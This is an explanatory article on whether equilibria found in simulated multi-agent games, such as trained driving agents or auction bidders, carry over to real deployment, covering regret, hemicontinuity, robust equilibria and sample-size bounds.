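# Whether equilibria in simulated multi-agent environments match those of real deployment

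## What would it mean for a simulated equilibrium to match a real one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the choices of others as well as its own. Economists use it to analyse auctions and markets, and computer scientists use it for groups of software agents, such as trading programs or self-driving cars. Many of these situations are too complicated to write down and solve on paper, so analysts let agents interact in a simulator and look for an equilibrium, a stable outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They usually hope that the equilibrium will still hold once the agents trade on a real exchange or drive on a real road. It can fail to hold in several ways, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

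### Games, equilibria and regret

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Game theorists call such a combination a profile. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep left or keep right. If they follow the same rule, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −5. Each cell in the table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

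| | Second keeps left | Second keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps left** | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| **First keeps right** | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

A driver who always keeps left plays a pure strategy. A driver who picks a side at random, with fixed probabilities, plays a mixed strategy, and the payoff is then an average over the possible outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This game has three: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin. The third is an equilibrium because either side earns ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2 against a coin-tosser, so neither driver gains by changing alone. It is also a bad outcome, since both drivers would earn 1 if they kept to the same side.

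Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. If σ is a profile, σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ player i's payoff, then player i's regret is

$$\max_{s'} u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma),$$

the most that player could gain by switching to some other strategy s′ while everyone else stays put. The regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any player. When one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, each would gain 6 by switching, so the regret is 6. At a Nash equilibrium it is zero.

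Now suppose the second driver always keeps left and the first does so 99 times in 100. The first driver earns 0.94 on average but would earn 1 by always keeping left, so the regret is 0.06. This profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 0.06 or more, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Simulations mostly produce profiles of this kind, because training stops while players could still gain slightly by changing strategy.

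An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches alone to another pure strategy loses by it, and its margin is the smallest such loss. Keeping left together is strict, with a margin of 6. The coin-tossing equilibrium is not strict, because a driver who stops tossing the coin loses nothing.

The definition does not specify how players would reach an equilibrium. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, called it heroic to assume that every agent maximises its payoff with a clear understanding of the world and that its expectations about the other agents are correct. Evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, assumes less, and Mailath concluded that in a range of settings agents do eventually play a Nash equilibrium.

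On either account, the prediction concerns agents that adapt to one another. Two programs with frozen policies, one keeping left and one keeping right, will collide every time they meet. Their regret of 6 is an incentive to change, but neither program can act on it. So even a perfect copy of the real game yields a forecast only if the agent, or a developer who retrains it, responds to regret.

### Why analysts simulate

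Few situations of practical interest fit in four cells as the drivers' game does. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) reports that full specification has proved feasible only for artificial games, such as board and card games, and for highly stylised versions of real situations. A stylised model leaves things out because the mathematics requires it, and the omissions may be systematic. A simulator can more easily include agents that differ from one another, complicated information and effects that compound over time.

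Simulation alone has the opposite weakness. A simulator can produce almost any outcome under some set of agent behaviours, so it predicts very little without a theory of how agents behave. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the analyst runs the simulator to estimate the payoffs for each strategy profile, then solves the resulting game with standard methods.

The approach took shape around 2001 and 2002. Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game with a deliberately restricted set of strategies to work by Armantier and co-authors in 2000. The earliest published game model they could find that was estimated by simulating ready-made strategies is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies for agents forming a supply chain through an auction, and identified approximate equilibria among them. Walsh then joined a group at IBM, which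 in 2002 published the first explicit argument for equilibrium analysis of games estimated this way. The group studied pricing and bidding with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Twenty agents with three strategies each have about 3.5 billion possible profiles, but only 231 if the agents are interchangeable, because then only the number of agents playing each strategy matters. Wellman named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006).

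In a 2003 research tournament, programs acting as computer manufacturers competed for parts and customers over a simulated year and fell into bouts of ruinous price cutting. An early application of empirical games helped explain why, but each run of the simulator took seven hours of processor time.

### Three layers, and where error gets in

Any such study involves three different objects. The real game, which Wellman and colleagues call the underlying game, is the situation the agents will actually face. The simulator is a model of that situation. The empirical game is the table of estimated payoffs that the analyst solves. The analyst finds an equilibrium of the empirical game to learn about the real one.

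In Wellman and colleagues' running example, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another by sealed bid, and the winner of each pays the winning bid. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of the goods already won. Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of these fractions and averaged the payoffs. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Everyone using 0.3 is therefore a strict equilibrium with a margin of 7.3, and it is the only equilibrium of this empirical game.

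The simulator could differ from a real auction of this kind in several ways. Real bidders may value the goods differently from the simulated ones, which is an error in payoffs. They may have strategies that the simulator does not allow, such as agreeing in advance who wins what. They may have information about their rivals that simulated bidders lack. They may expect to meet again next month, in which case the simulator has the wrong horizon. There may also be more of them, and that error alone is enough to overturn the result. In the five-bidder version that Wellman and colleagues also simulated, everyone earns 37.6 when all bid 0.3, but a lone bidder who moves to 0.5 earns 39.2, so all bidding 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium.

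Further errors enter between the simulator and the empirical game. The simulator can run any rule that maps a bidder's valuation and the results so far to a bid, but the table covers only three. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder who uses 0.4 against two who use 0.3. That bidder earns 50.5, which reduces the loss from leaving the equilibrium from 7.3 to about 1. The table has no entry for 0.2, and if a bidder gained by switching to it, the equilibrium would no longer hold. The table also treats a whole bidding plan as a single choice made at the start, which leaves out the order of events and what bidders learn along the way. In larger studies, analysts often use a handful of players to represent hundreds, so an error in population can enter at this stage too. Each payoff also contains sampling noise because it is an average over a limited number of runs.

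More computing reliably removes only one of these errors, sampling noise. Wellman and colleagues concede that, except in the limit, there are usually no strong theoretical connections between the solutions of a game with restricted strategies and those of the full game, so confidence rests largely on experiments. A statistical guarantee about an empirical game applies only to the simulator and the strategies the analyst chose to include. No number of simulator runs can show how far that guarantee extends to the real game.

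### Precision, recall and selection

A simulated equilibrium can match a real one in more than one sense. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) considers an analyst who cannot be sure that a model's payoffs are exactly right. The analyst might want assurance that an equilibrium of the model is close to an equilibrium of the real game, or that they have not overlooked any equilibrium of the real game. These two aims call for different solution concepts.

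Researchers on empirical games measure success at these aims by precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of reported equilibria that are real, and recall is the share of real equilibria that the analyst reports. An analyst of the drivers' game who reports only "both keep left" has perfect precision and a recall of one third. A reported equilibrium with no counterpart in the real game is called spurious, and a real one that the analyst doesn't report is called missed.

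Sampling noise alone can greatly reduce precision. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games, each with 27 pure profiles, and checked which profiles passed as approximate equilibria after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 simulation runs per profile. Many of the equilibria found at 100 runs were spurious, and the spurious ones steadily disappeared as the number of runs increased. They used 10,000 runs of the same simulator to determine the true equilibria, so the experiment measures the effect of sampling noise but not of errors in the simulator itself.

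Recall can fail even without noise. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained pairs of agents on a small grid where either agent could collect plants worth 1, or both could step on a stag together for 5 each. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and gives a higher reward than collecting plants. None of the pairs that learned by ordinary independent training found it, so a list of the game's equilibria based on the training results would have omitted the best one.

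A literal count of spurious and missed equilibria is too strict. Suppose a simulator puts the payoff from both keeping left at 1.1 instead of 1. The mixed equilibrium shifts from keeping left 50 per cent of the time to about 49.6 per cent. The count would record one spurious equilibrium and one missed, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by asking for small regret instead of exact agreement, so that a false positive does little harm if it is an approximate equilibrium of the game of interest. The paper also points out that small changes in payoffs can add or remove equilibria, and that whether this happens depends on what mathematicians call hemicontinuity.

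Perfect precision and recall still leave the problem of equilibrium selection. An analyst who has the drivers' table exactly right and reports all three equilibria still does not know which side of the road a car should drive on. Keeping left is part of a real equilibrium, but a car that keeps left will crash in a country where everyone keeps right.

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced the same failure in a larger game. Ten agents moved around a grid towards changing goals, seeing only what was near them, with a reward of 1 for each goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Across twenty separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The game may also allow conventions that these runs did not find. An agent earned high rewards among its training partners but lower ones when placed with nine agents that followed the other convention. The test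 took place in the same simulator as the training, so no error in payoffs, strategies or horizon can explain the loss. The agent did not know which convention its new group followed. Adding twenty observations of that group's behaviour to training, two for each of its ten members, was enough to lead the agent to the group's convention.

Which equilibrium a simulation reaches matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that every equilibrium strategy in these games has the same worst-case guarantee, so a program that has fully converged in simulation keeps that guarantee against any opponent. When players need to coordinate, there can be a very large number of possible conventions. In another of their experiments, a speaker had 20 symbols to name three landmarks, which allows 6,840 incompatible languages.

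How much a mismatch between equilibria matters in practice depends on which agents interact. In the simulations in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022), cars also developed different "driving cultures", learning to give way at an intersection in different orders in different training runs. The total cost at the worst equilibrium observed was less than 1.5 times that of the best outcome observed. This ratio understates the true one because computing every equilibrium was not feasible. Still, it suggests that cars from a single training run might do well together under any of these cultures. Problems would be more likely where cars from two runs share an intersection.

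Even that does not always happen. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method called NOMAD and a test that paired driving agents from independent training runs in every combination. Agents did almost as well with agents from other runs as with copies of themselves, both in success rate and in how realistic their driving was, across all the pairs of cities in the test. But all the agents shared a training method and a simulator, so the result is weaker evidence about how they would drive among human drivers in Singapore, who share neither.

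## If the simulation gets payoffs slightly wrong, which equilibria survive?

Suppose a simulator has the right players, strategies, information and horizon, but the wrong payoffs. Such errors are hard to avoid because payoffs depend on quantities that must be estimated, such as fuel costs or attitudes to risk. Small payoff errors cause only small errors in some equilibria, but this isn't true of all equilibria, as a game with two strategies can show.

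Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, x if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses B** | 0, 0 | x, x |

The game has three equilibria when x is positive, two when it is zero and one when it is negative. Both players choosing A, written (A,A), is an equilibrium for every x. A player who abandons (B,B) alone gets 0 instead of x. At x = 0.01, switching lowers the player's payoff by 0.01, so (B,B) is a strict equilibrium. At x = 0, switching makes no difference, so (B,B) is still an equilibrium but not a strict one. At x = −0.01, switching raises the payoff by 0.01, so (B,B) is not an equilibrium. When x is positive there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses B with probability 1/(1 + x), or about 99 per cent of the time at x = 0.01.

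Suppose x is 0.01 in the real game and −0.01 in the simulator. The simulator's payoff is wrong by only 0.02 in a game where players can earn 1, but the simulator's only equilibrium is (A,A). If the real players have settled on (B,B), they earn 0.01 each, and neither will switch alone because that would reduce their payoff to 0. An analyst who forecast a payoff of 1 is wrong by 0.99, about fifty times the error in the simulator.

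### Upper and lower hemicontinuity

The equilibrium correspondence assigns to each game the set of all its equilibria. *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs* (Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl, 2018) describes the two senses in which such a correspondence can be continuous. Let the distance between two games with the same players and strategies be the largest difference between corresponding payoffs.

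The equilibrium correspondence is upper hemicontinuous at a game G if all equilibria of games close enough to G lie near equilibria of G. It is lower hemicontinuous at G if every equilibrium of G has an equilibrium near it in all games close enough to G. "Near" means within any chosen tolerance, and a tighter tolerance may require games closer to G.

Upper hemicontinuity holds at every finite game. To prove it, take a sequence of games whose payoffs uᵏ converge to the payoffs u of G. Let σᵏ be an equilibrium of the k-th game, and suppose that these equilibria converge to some profile σ. No player gains by switching in the k-th game, so for every player i and every strategy s,

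$$u_i^k(\sigma^k) \ \ge\ u_i^k(s, \sigma_{-i}^k).$$

Each side is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, so each side converges as k grows. If one sequence is never below another, its limit is not below the other's limit either. Therefore

$$u_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ u_i(s, \sigma_{-i}),$$

and σ is an equilibrium of G.

Suppose upper hemicontinuity failed at G. Then for some distance d > 0 there would be a sequence of games converging to G, each with an equilibrium at least d away from every equilibrium of G. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, some subsequence of those equilibria must converge. By the argument above, its limit would be an equilibrium of G, but it would also lie at least d away from every equilibrium of G, which is impossible. The proof requires payoffs that vary continuously with the players' strategies. This is true of all finite games but not of some games with a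 continuum of choices.

Lower hemicontinuity fails because a condition that holds with exact equality can be broken by an arbitrarily small change in payoffs. At x = 0, the condition that nobody gains by leaving (B,B) is 0 ≥ 0. If x falls by a millionth, the condition becomes −0.000001 ≥ 0, which is false. There is no other equilibrium near (B,B), because A is now strictly better than B whatever the other player does.

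A small payoff error can eliminate many more equilibria than one. Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, considers games with a parameter that analysts calibrate from data, such as the players' aversion to risk. In one example, two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. The second does best by matching the first, and the first does best by picking c times the second's number, up to a maximum of 1. If c is exactly 1, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. If c is slightly below 1, the only equilibrium is (0, 0), and if c is slightly above 1, the only equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). When the true value of c is 1, an estimate will almost never equal it exactly, however much data the analyst uses, so solving the estimated game will miss nearly all the equilibria.

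### The guarantee depends on which game stays fixed

Both properties compare one fixed game with nearby games. The fixed game can be the real one or the simulated one, and the properties mean very different things in practice depending on which it is.

Suppose first that the real game stays fixed while developers build increasingly accurate simulators of it. Upper hemicontinuity at the real game rules out spurious equilibria in the limit. If the simulators' errors shrink to zero and their equilibria converge to some profile, that profile is also an equilibrium of the real game. But a real equilibrium may be absent from every simulator, however small the error. If the real x is 0 and successive simulators use −0.1, −0.01 and −0.001, each simulator has (A,A) as its only equilibrium, although (B,B) is also an equilibrium of the real game. With errors of the same size in the other direction,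 every simulator would have had (B,B) as an equilibrium too, and an analyst seldom knows the direction of the error.

More often an analyst has a single simulator and believes that the real game is close to it. Upper hemicontinuity means that every equilibrium of a real game close enough to the simulated one lies near a simulated equilibrium, so none is missed. But a simulated equilibrium may have no real counterpart. A simulator with x = 0 has the equilibria (A,A) and (B,B). If the real x is 0.01, each of the three real equilibria lies close to one of these two, including the mixed one, in which players choose B 99 per cent of the time. If the real x is −0.01, (B,B) has no real counterpart.

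Against spurious equilibria, Mailath and colleagues recommend some version of strategic stability, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced. Against missed ones they recommend ε-equilibria.

The second guarantee applies only when the simulated and real games are "close enough", and in the opening example they were not. The simulator had x = −0.01, the real game had x = 0.01, and the simulator missed (B,B) even though upper hemicontinuity holds at every finite game. If x is the only payoff in doubt, a simulator with x = −0.01 is safe only against errors below 0.01, and the actual error was 0.02. With x = −0.0001 in the simulator, the safe range would shrink to 0.0001. Upper or lower hemicontinuity guarantees that a safe range exists but does not give its size, so an analyst who knows only that the simulator is "accurate to within 2 per cent" cannot tell whether that is accurate enough.

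### Strict equilibria survive errors below half their margin

For strict equilibria the safe range is easy to work out. Let s\* be a strict equilibrium of the simulated game with margin g, so that any player who switches alone loses at least g. Write v for the simulated payoffs and u for the real ones, and suppose that no payoff is wrong by more than δ. At worst, the simulator overstates what a player gets by staying by δ and understates what the player gets by switching by δ. So for every player i and every other strategy s,

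$$u_i(s^*) - u_i(s, s^*_{-i}) \ \ge\ [v_i(s^*) - \delta] - [v_i(s, s^*_{-i}) + \delta] \ \ge\ g - 2\delta.$$

When δ is less than g/2, the right-hand side is positive, so the same profile is a strict equilibrium of the real game, with a margin of at least g − 2δ. Exchanging u and v shows the converse, that a strict equilibrium of the real game with margin g is also a strict equilibrium of the simulated game if the simulator's payoff errors stay below g/2.

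In the A/B game, (A,A) has a margin of 1 and survives any error below 0.5. At x = 0.01, (B,B) has a margin of 0.01 and survives any error below 0.005. In general, this bound of half the margin can't be improved. For example, an error of 0.006 could lower each player's payoff at (B,B) from 0.01 to 0.004 and raise the payoff for switching from 0 to 0.006, so both players would want to switch.

The rule also applies to the three-bidder auction of Wellman and colleagues, in which each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what a good is worth to it. When the available fractions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the equilibrium in which everyone bids 0.3 has a margin of 7.3, so it survives payoff errors below 3.65, or about 7 per cent of the 51.5 that each bidder earns. If a bidder can also choose 0.4, the margin falls to about 1 and the tolerable error to about 0.5, or 1 per cent. Adding strategies to a game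 can never raise an equilibrium's margin, and allowing more closely spaced bids usually lowers it, because neighbouring bids earn almost the same.

Not every error counts against the margin. The proof uses only the payoffs at the equilibrium and the payoffs after one player has switched. In the auction with three fractions, those payoffs come from three of the ten distinct combinations of bids: all bidders at 0.3, one bidder switched to 0.5, and one bidder switched to 0.7. This equilibrium would hold however wrong the simulator was about the other seven, so a developer who can check only some payoffs against reality should start with those three. Errors that raise both sides of a comparison equally also cancel out, so a simulator that overstates every payoff by 10 has exactly the right equilibria.

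### Essential, regular and stable equilibria

A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player who randomises must be indifferent between the strategies in the mix. The half-margin rule therefore does not apply. Many mixed equilibria still survive small payoff errors with slightly different probabilities, as the drivers' coin-tossing equilibrium did.

Wu and Jiang named this kind of robustness in a 1962 paper, and *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) continues their work. An equilibrium is essential if every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium near it. At x = 0, (A,A) is essential and (B,B) is not. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl note that all the equilibria of a game are essential exactly when the equilibrium correspondence is lower hemicontinuous at that game.

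Nobody can check every nearby game one by one. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, used a test that needs only the game itself. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second players choose B. The first player's gain from choosing B instead of A is (1 + x)q − 1. At an equilibrium, each player either uses a single strategy or is indifferent between the two, so

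$$p(1-p)\,[(1+x)q - 1] = 0, \qquad q(1-q)\,[(1+x)p - 1] = 0.$$

Every equilibrium solves these equations, but some solutions are not equilibria, such as one player choosing A and the other B. Harsanyi calls an equilibrium regular if the Jacobian, the determinant of the matrix of the equations' partial derivatives, is not zero there. In that case, by the implicit function theorem, a small change in the payoffs moves the solution slightly and cannot make it disappear.

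The determinant is 1 at (A,A), x² at (B,B), and −(x/(1 + x))² at the mixed equilibrium, so (B,B) is irregular only when x = 0. Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, proved that every regular equilibrium is essential. A regular equilibrium is also quasi-strong, meaning that any strategy a player leaves unused would earn strictly less than the ones they use, so a slight change in payoffs does not make an unused strategy attractive.

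As x falls towards zero, the probability 1/(1 + x) rises towards 1, so the mixed equilibrium moves towards (B,B). The two meet at x = 0, and both disappear when x is negative. Mathematicians track such mergers with the index, a whole number attached to each connected group of equilibria. Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, use two facts about it: every strict equilibrium has index +1, and the indices of a game add up to +1. At x = 0.01 the two strict equilibria contribute +2, so the mixed one must have index −1. At x = 0 the strict equilibrium (A,A) contributes the full +1, leaving 0 for (B,B). A group with a nonzero index always has an equilibrium near it after a small enough change in payoffs, but a group with index 0 may not, so an analyst can sometimes identify a fragile equilibrium by adding up the indices.

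Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, instead asked which equilibria are self-enforcing. They listed three conditions that seemed necessary. Backwards induction requires players to choose well at every later stage of a game, iterated dominance allows the analyst to delete inferior strategies one after another, and invariance requires the same answer for equivalent descriptions of one game. They applied their concept to sets of equilibria because a game may have no single equilibrium that is robust enough.

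*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) restates the original definition in terms of slips. Each player must play every strategy with at least some tiny probability. A set of equilibria is stable if, for all sufficiently small slips, the game has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller set within it has this property. In the A/B game at x = 0, suppose players who intend to play B choose A by mistake once in a million times. Then A earns a millionth against them and B earns nothing, so (B,B) is not stable. At x = 0.01, (B,B) withstands slip rates of up to 1 in 101, above which A earns more than B.

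Slips are a narrower test than payoff errors because, as Govindan and Wilson point out, they correspond to only a small class of the possible payoff changes. They still prefer stability, because an equilibrium can withstand every small payoff change and still use strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. That preference is reasonable in a theory of what rational players should do. But a simulator's errors need not look like slips, so the wider class is the relevant one for an analyst who doubts the payoffs. Stability is also hard to check in applications, which Govindan and Wilson call "a forbidding task", because it involves mapping the equilibria of all the perturbed games and studying the shape of the result.

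### Are almost all games well behaved?

Mathematically, these failures of lower hemicontinuity are exceptional. Harsanyi proved that almost all finite games have only regular equilibria. "Almost all" means that, among games of a given size, the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce an exception with probability zero. Together with van Damme's result, this implies that in almost all such games every equilibrium is essential and lower hemicontinuity holds. Harsanyi also showed that almost all games have a finite and odd number of equilibria. The A/B game fits this pattern, with three equilibria when x is positive, one when x is negative, and two in the exceptional case x = 0.

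Harsanyi's theorem alone doesn't show that almost all games like the A/B game, in which both players always get the same payoff, are regular. Such games have measure zero among all games, so every one of them could be an exception without contradicting the theorem. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) proves that almost all games with identical payoffs are in fact regular, as are almost all potential games, a wider class in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to switch.

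The larger difficulty is that "almost all" doesn't specify how small the payoff errors must be for an equilibrium to survive. The A/B game with x = 0.0001 is regular, yet an error of 0.0002 can destroy (B,B). If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, it has no chance of being exactly 0 but a 2 per cent chance of being within 0.02 of it. Larger games have more near-ties. With ten players and eleven strategies each, there are 100 ways for a single player to switch away from a pure equilibrium, and the equilibrium's margin is the smallest loss from any of these switches. If the losses were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would average about 0.01.

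Analysts who change payoffs on purpose are also likely to run into an exception. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, study economists who estimate firms' payoffs from past behaviour and then alter them to predict the effect of, say, a subsidy. They state that the set of equilibrium outcomes generically has discontinuities as the payoffs vary. This is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, because changing the payoffs gradually can take a game across a boundary even though almost no games lie on it. Suppose each of two airlines earns 1 if it serves a route alone, d if both serve it, and 0 if it stays out. If d is 0.01, the only equilibrium is for both to fly. If d is −0.01, that equilibrium is replaced by two in which only one airline flies and a mixed one in which each flies about 99 per cent of the time. Kline and Tamer propose predicting a set of possible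 outcomes, with probabilities, and prove conditions under which this broader prediction varies continuously.

### Ties that come from the order of moves

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every payoff in the table can vary independently of the others, which is not true of a game played in stages. In an example from Pahl and Pimienta, a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it and the incumbent get 2 each. If it enters, the two firms simultaneously choose between two options, which could be technical standards S and T. Each cell lists the entrant's payoff first.

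| | Incumbent chooses S | Incumbent chooses T |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter and choose S** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter and choose T** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The game has one strict equilibrium, in which the firm enters and both choose S. It also has infinitely many equilibria in which the firm stays out because the incumbent would choose T with a probability of at least one third. The two cells in the top row are equal because the incumbent's choice has no effect when the firm stays out. Changing the value of staying out from 2 to 2.1 changes both cells equally, so the tie remains and the game still has infinitely many equilibria. No small change to the payoffs at the ends of the game moves this table out of Harsanyi's exceptional set.

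Staying out therefore survives any small payoff error that preserves the tie, but it may not survive one that breaks the tie. Suppose the real incumbent has to prepare for one standard before it knows whether the other firm will enter, and preparing for T costs 0.01 more than preparing for S, a difference the simulator omits. The entrant will never enter and choose T, since that earns at most 1 and staying out earns 2. Against either of the entrant's other strategies, the incumbent now does better with S. The entrant can work this out, so it enters, and no equilibrium remains in which it is even likely to stay out. The 0.01 cost has this effect even though, in the simulator, entering against an incumbent that chooses T would leave the entrant at least 1 worse off than staying out.

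The index leads to the same conclusion without relying on preparation costs. The strict equilibrium has index +1, so the group in which the firm stays out has index 0. Pahl and Pimienta prove a general result for two-player games with a time structure and otherwise generic payoffs. In these games, a group of equilibria survives all small payoff changes, in the game and in every equivalent version of it, exactly when its index is not zero.

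Sampling noise alone can break such a tie in simulation. An analyst who estimates the two top cells from separate runs might get 2.003 for the incumbent in one and 1.998 in the other. If S happens to look better, the empirical game has no equilibrium in which the firm stays out, and if T does, it has one. More runs shrink the gap but do not close it, so the answer still depends on chance after a million runs. Reusing the same random draws for both cells would preserve the tie. *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* argues more generally that a payoff table is often an inadequate representation of a game with a time structure. Its argument concerns learning and evolutionary dynamics, which are almost always robust in games defined by a table but in general are not robust in games defined by a sequence of moves.

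Some equilibria of games played over time do survive small payoff errors. *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2009) studies games that move from state to state as the players act, such as an industry in which firms invest year after year. It considers equilibria in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state and is a best reply in every state, including states that play never reaches. Almost all such games have finitely many of these equilibria, and all of them are essential. The result does not cover strategies that depend on the past, such as a firm's threat to start a price war if a rival ever undercuts it.

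## Can accepting near-equilibria ensure that no real equilibrium is missed?

A tiny payoff error can remove an equilibrium from the simulated game, but players then gain only slightly by deviating from it. Mailath and colleagues therefore recommend that an analyst who wants to find every equilibrium of the real game look for the model's ε-equilibria, which include its exact equilibria. Their example has one player, who chooses between L and R. Suppose L is worth 0 and R is worth 0.01 in the model, but these values are swapped in the real game. The only equilibrium is then R in the model and L in the real game. But choosing L in the model gives up only 0.01, so an analyst who accepts any regret up to 0.02 will report both L and R.

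### How much tolerance is enough

Suppose the simulated and real games have the same players and strategies, and no payoff differs between them by more than ε. Write u for the real payoffs and v for the simulated ones. Let E(u) be the set of exact equilibria of the real game, and let a subscript denote the regret allowed. Then

$$E(u)\ \subseteq\ E_{2\varepsilon}(v)\ \subseteq\ E_{4\varepsilon}(u).$$

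Every real equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the simulated game, and every 2ε-equilibrium of the simulated game is a 4ε-equilibrium of the real one. Tuyls and co-authors proved the first part, and Areyan Viqueira and colleagues built on their work to prove both.

The proof is short. The payoff from a mixed profile is an average of payoffs in the table, so it also differs between the two games by at most ε. Take any profile σ, and let γ be its regret in the real game. For every player i and every strategy s,

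$$v_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - v_i(\sigma)\ \le\ [u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})+\varepsilon] - [u_i(\sigma)-\varepsilon]\ \le\ \gamma + 2\varepsilon.$$

Moving from one game to the other therefore raises a profile's regret by at most 2ε. A real equilibrium has zero real regret, so its simulated regret is at most 2ε. The bound applies in both directions, so a profile with simulated regret of 2ε has real regret of at most 4ε.

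In the A/B game, x was −0.01 in the simulator and 0.01 in reality. The payoff error was 0.02, so the analyst should accept regret up to 0.04. In the simulated game, (B,B) has a regret of 0.01 and the real game's mixed equilibrium has a regret of about 0.02, so the analyst would report both of the real equilibria that an exact solution missed.

A tolerance smaller than 2ε can miss a real equilibrium. Suppose a simulator assigns L a payoff of 0 and R a payoff of 2ε, when both are really worth ε. Then L is a real equilibrium, but its simulated regret is 2ε.

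Even if an analyst finds every near-equilibrium, the wider tolerance lets in less dependable profiles. An exact equilibrium of the simulated game has a real regret of at most 2ε, but some profiles on the longer list may have a real regret of 4ε. A developer who needs one dependable profile should therefore choose an exact simulated equilibrium and use the longer list only to learn what else might happen.

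Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, extended the coverage result to Bayesian games, in which players have private information, such as a bidder's own valuation. They proved that if a sequence of perturbed games converges to such a game, every equilibrium of that game is the limit of some sequence of ε-equilibria of the perturbed games. For finite games with a fixed payoff table, this follows from the inequality above, because the equilibrium's regret goes to zero as the errors shrink.

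With private information, the result depends on when players evaluate their regret. The general theorem uses average regret, measured before players learn their private information. A bidder who has a very high valuation in one auction out of a thousand, and loses 10 by bidding badly in it, has an average regret of only 0.01. To obtain small regret for almost every valuation, Jackson and colleagues also require the players' beliefs in the perturbed games to converge in a strong enough sense.

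The theorem weakens many arguments for discarding equilibria. In the A/B game at x = 0, (B,B) failed the stability test only because rare slips gave A an advantage of a millionth. (B,B) remains an ε-equilibrium for any ε above that, so the argument for discarding it holds only if players respond to a gain that small. Jackson and colleagues conclude that selection arguments based on perturbing a game are not robust to slight changes in the precision with which players optimise.

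*Can we use epsilon equilibrium as a refinement tool?*, a blog post on their paper, highlights a remark near its end that any convergent sequence of these ε-equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game. So in the limit, accepting near-equilibria misses no real equilibria and adds no false ones, though at any fixed ε it may add many.

### How many runs the guarantee requires

The theorem requires every payoff to be within ε at once. When the only error is sampling noise, an analyst can arrange this with high probability by running the simulator enough times. Suppose the payoffs in a single run vary over a range of at most c. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent runs misses the true mean by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²/c²). If the table has |Γ| payoffs, the chance that at least one misses is at most |Γ| times as large. Setting this equal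 to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c^2\,\ln(2|\Gamma|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs for each profile.

A game with three players and three strategies each has 27 profiles with three payoffs per profile, so |Γ| = 81. With c = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(3,240)/0.005, or about 1,617 runs per profile and 43,659 in all. The analyst then reports every profile with a simulated regret of at most 0.1. With 95 per cent confidence, the list includes every equilibrium of the game that the simulator defines, and no profile on it has a regret above 0.2 in that game.

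That is a weak guarantee when payoffs range only from 0 to 1. Reducing the final figure from 0.2 to 0.05 takes sixteen times as many runs, because m, the number of runs per profile, is proportional to 1/ε². It grows only logarithmically with the size of the table. A game with ten players and ten strategies each would need about 5,804 runs per profile at the original accuracy, but it has ten billion profiles.

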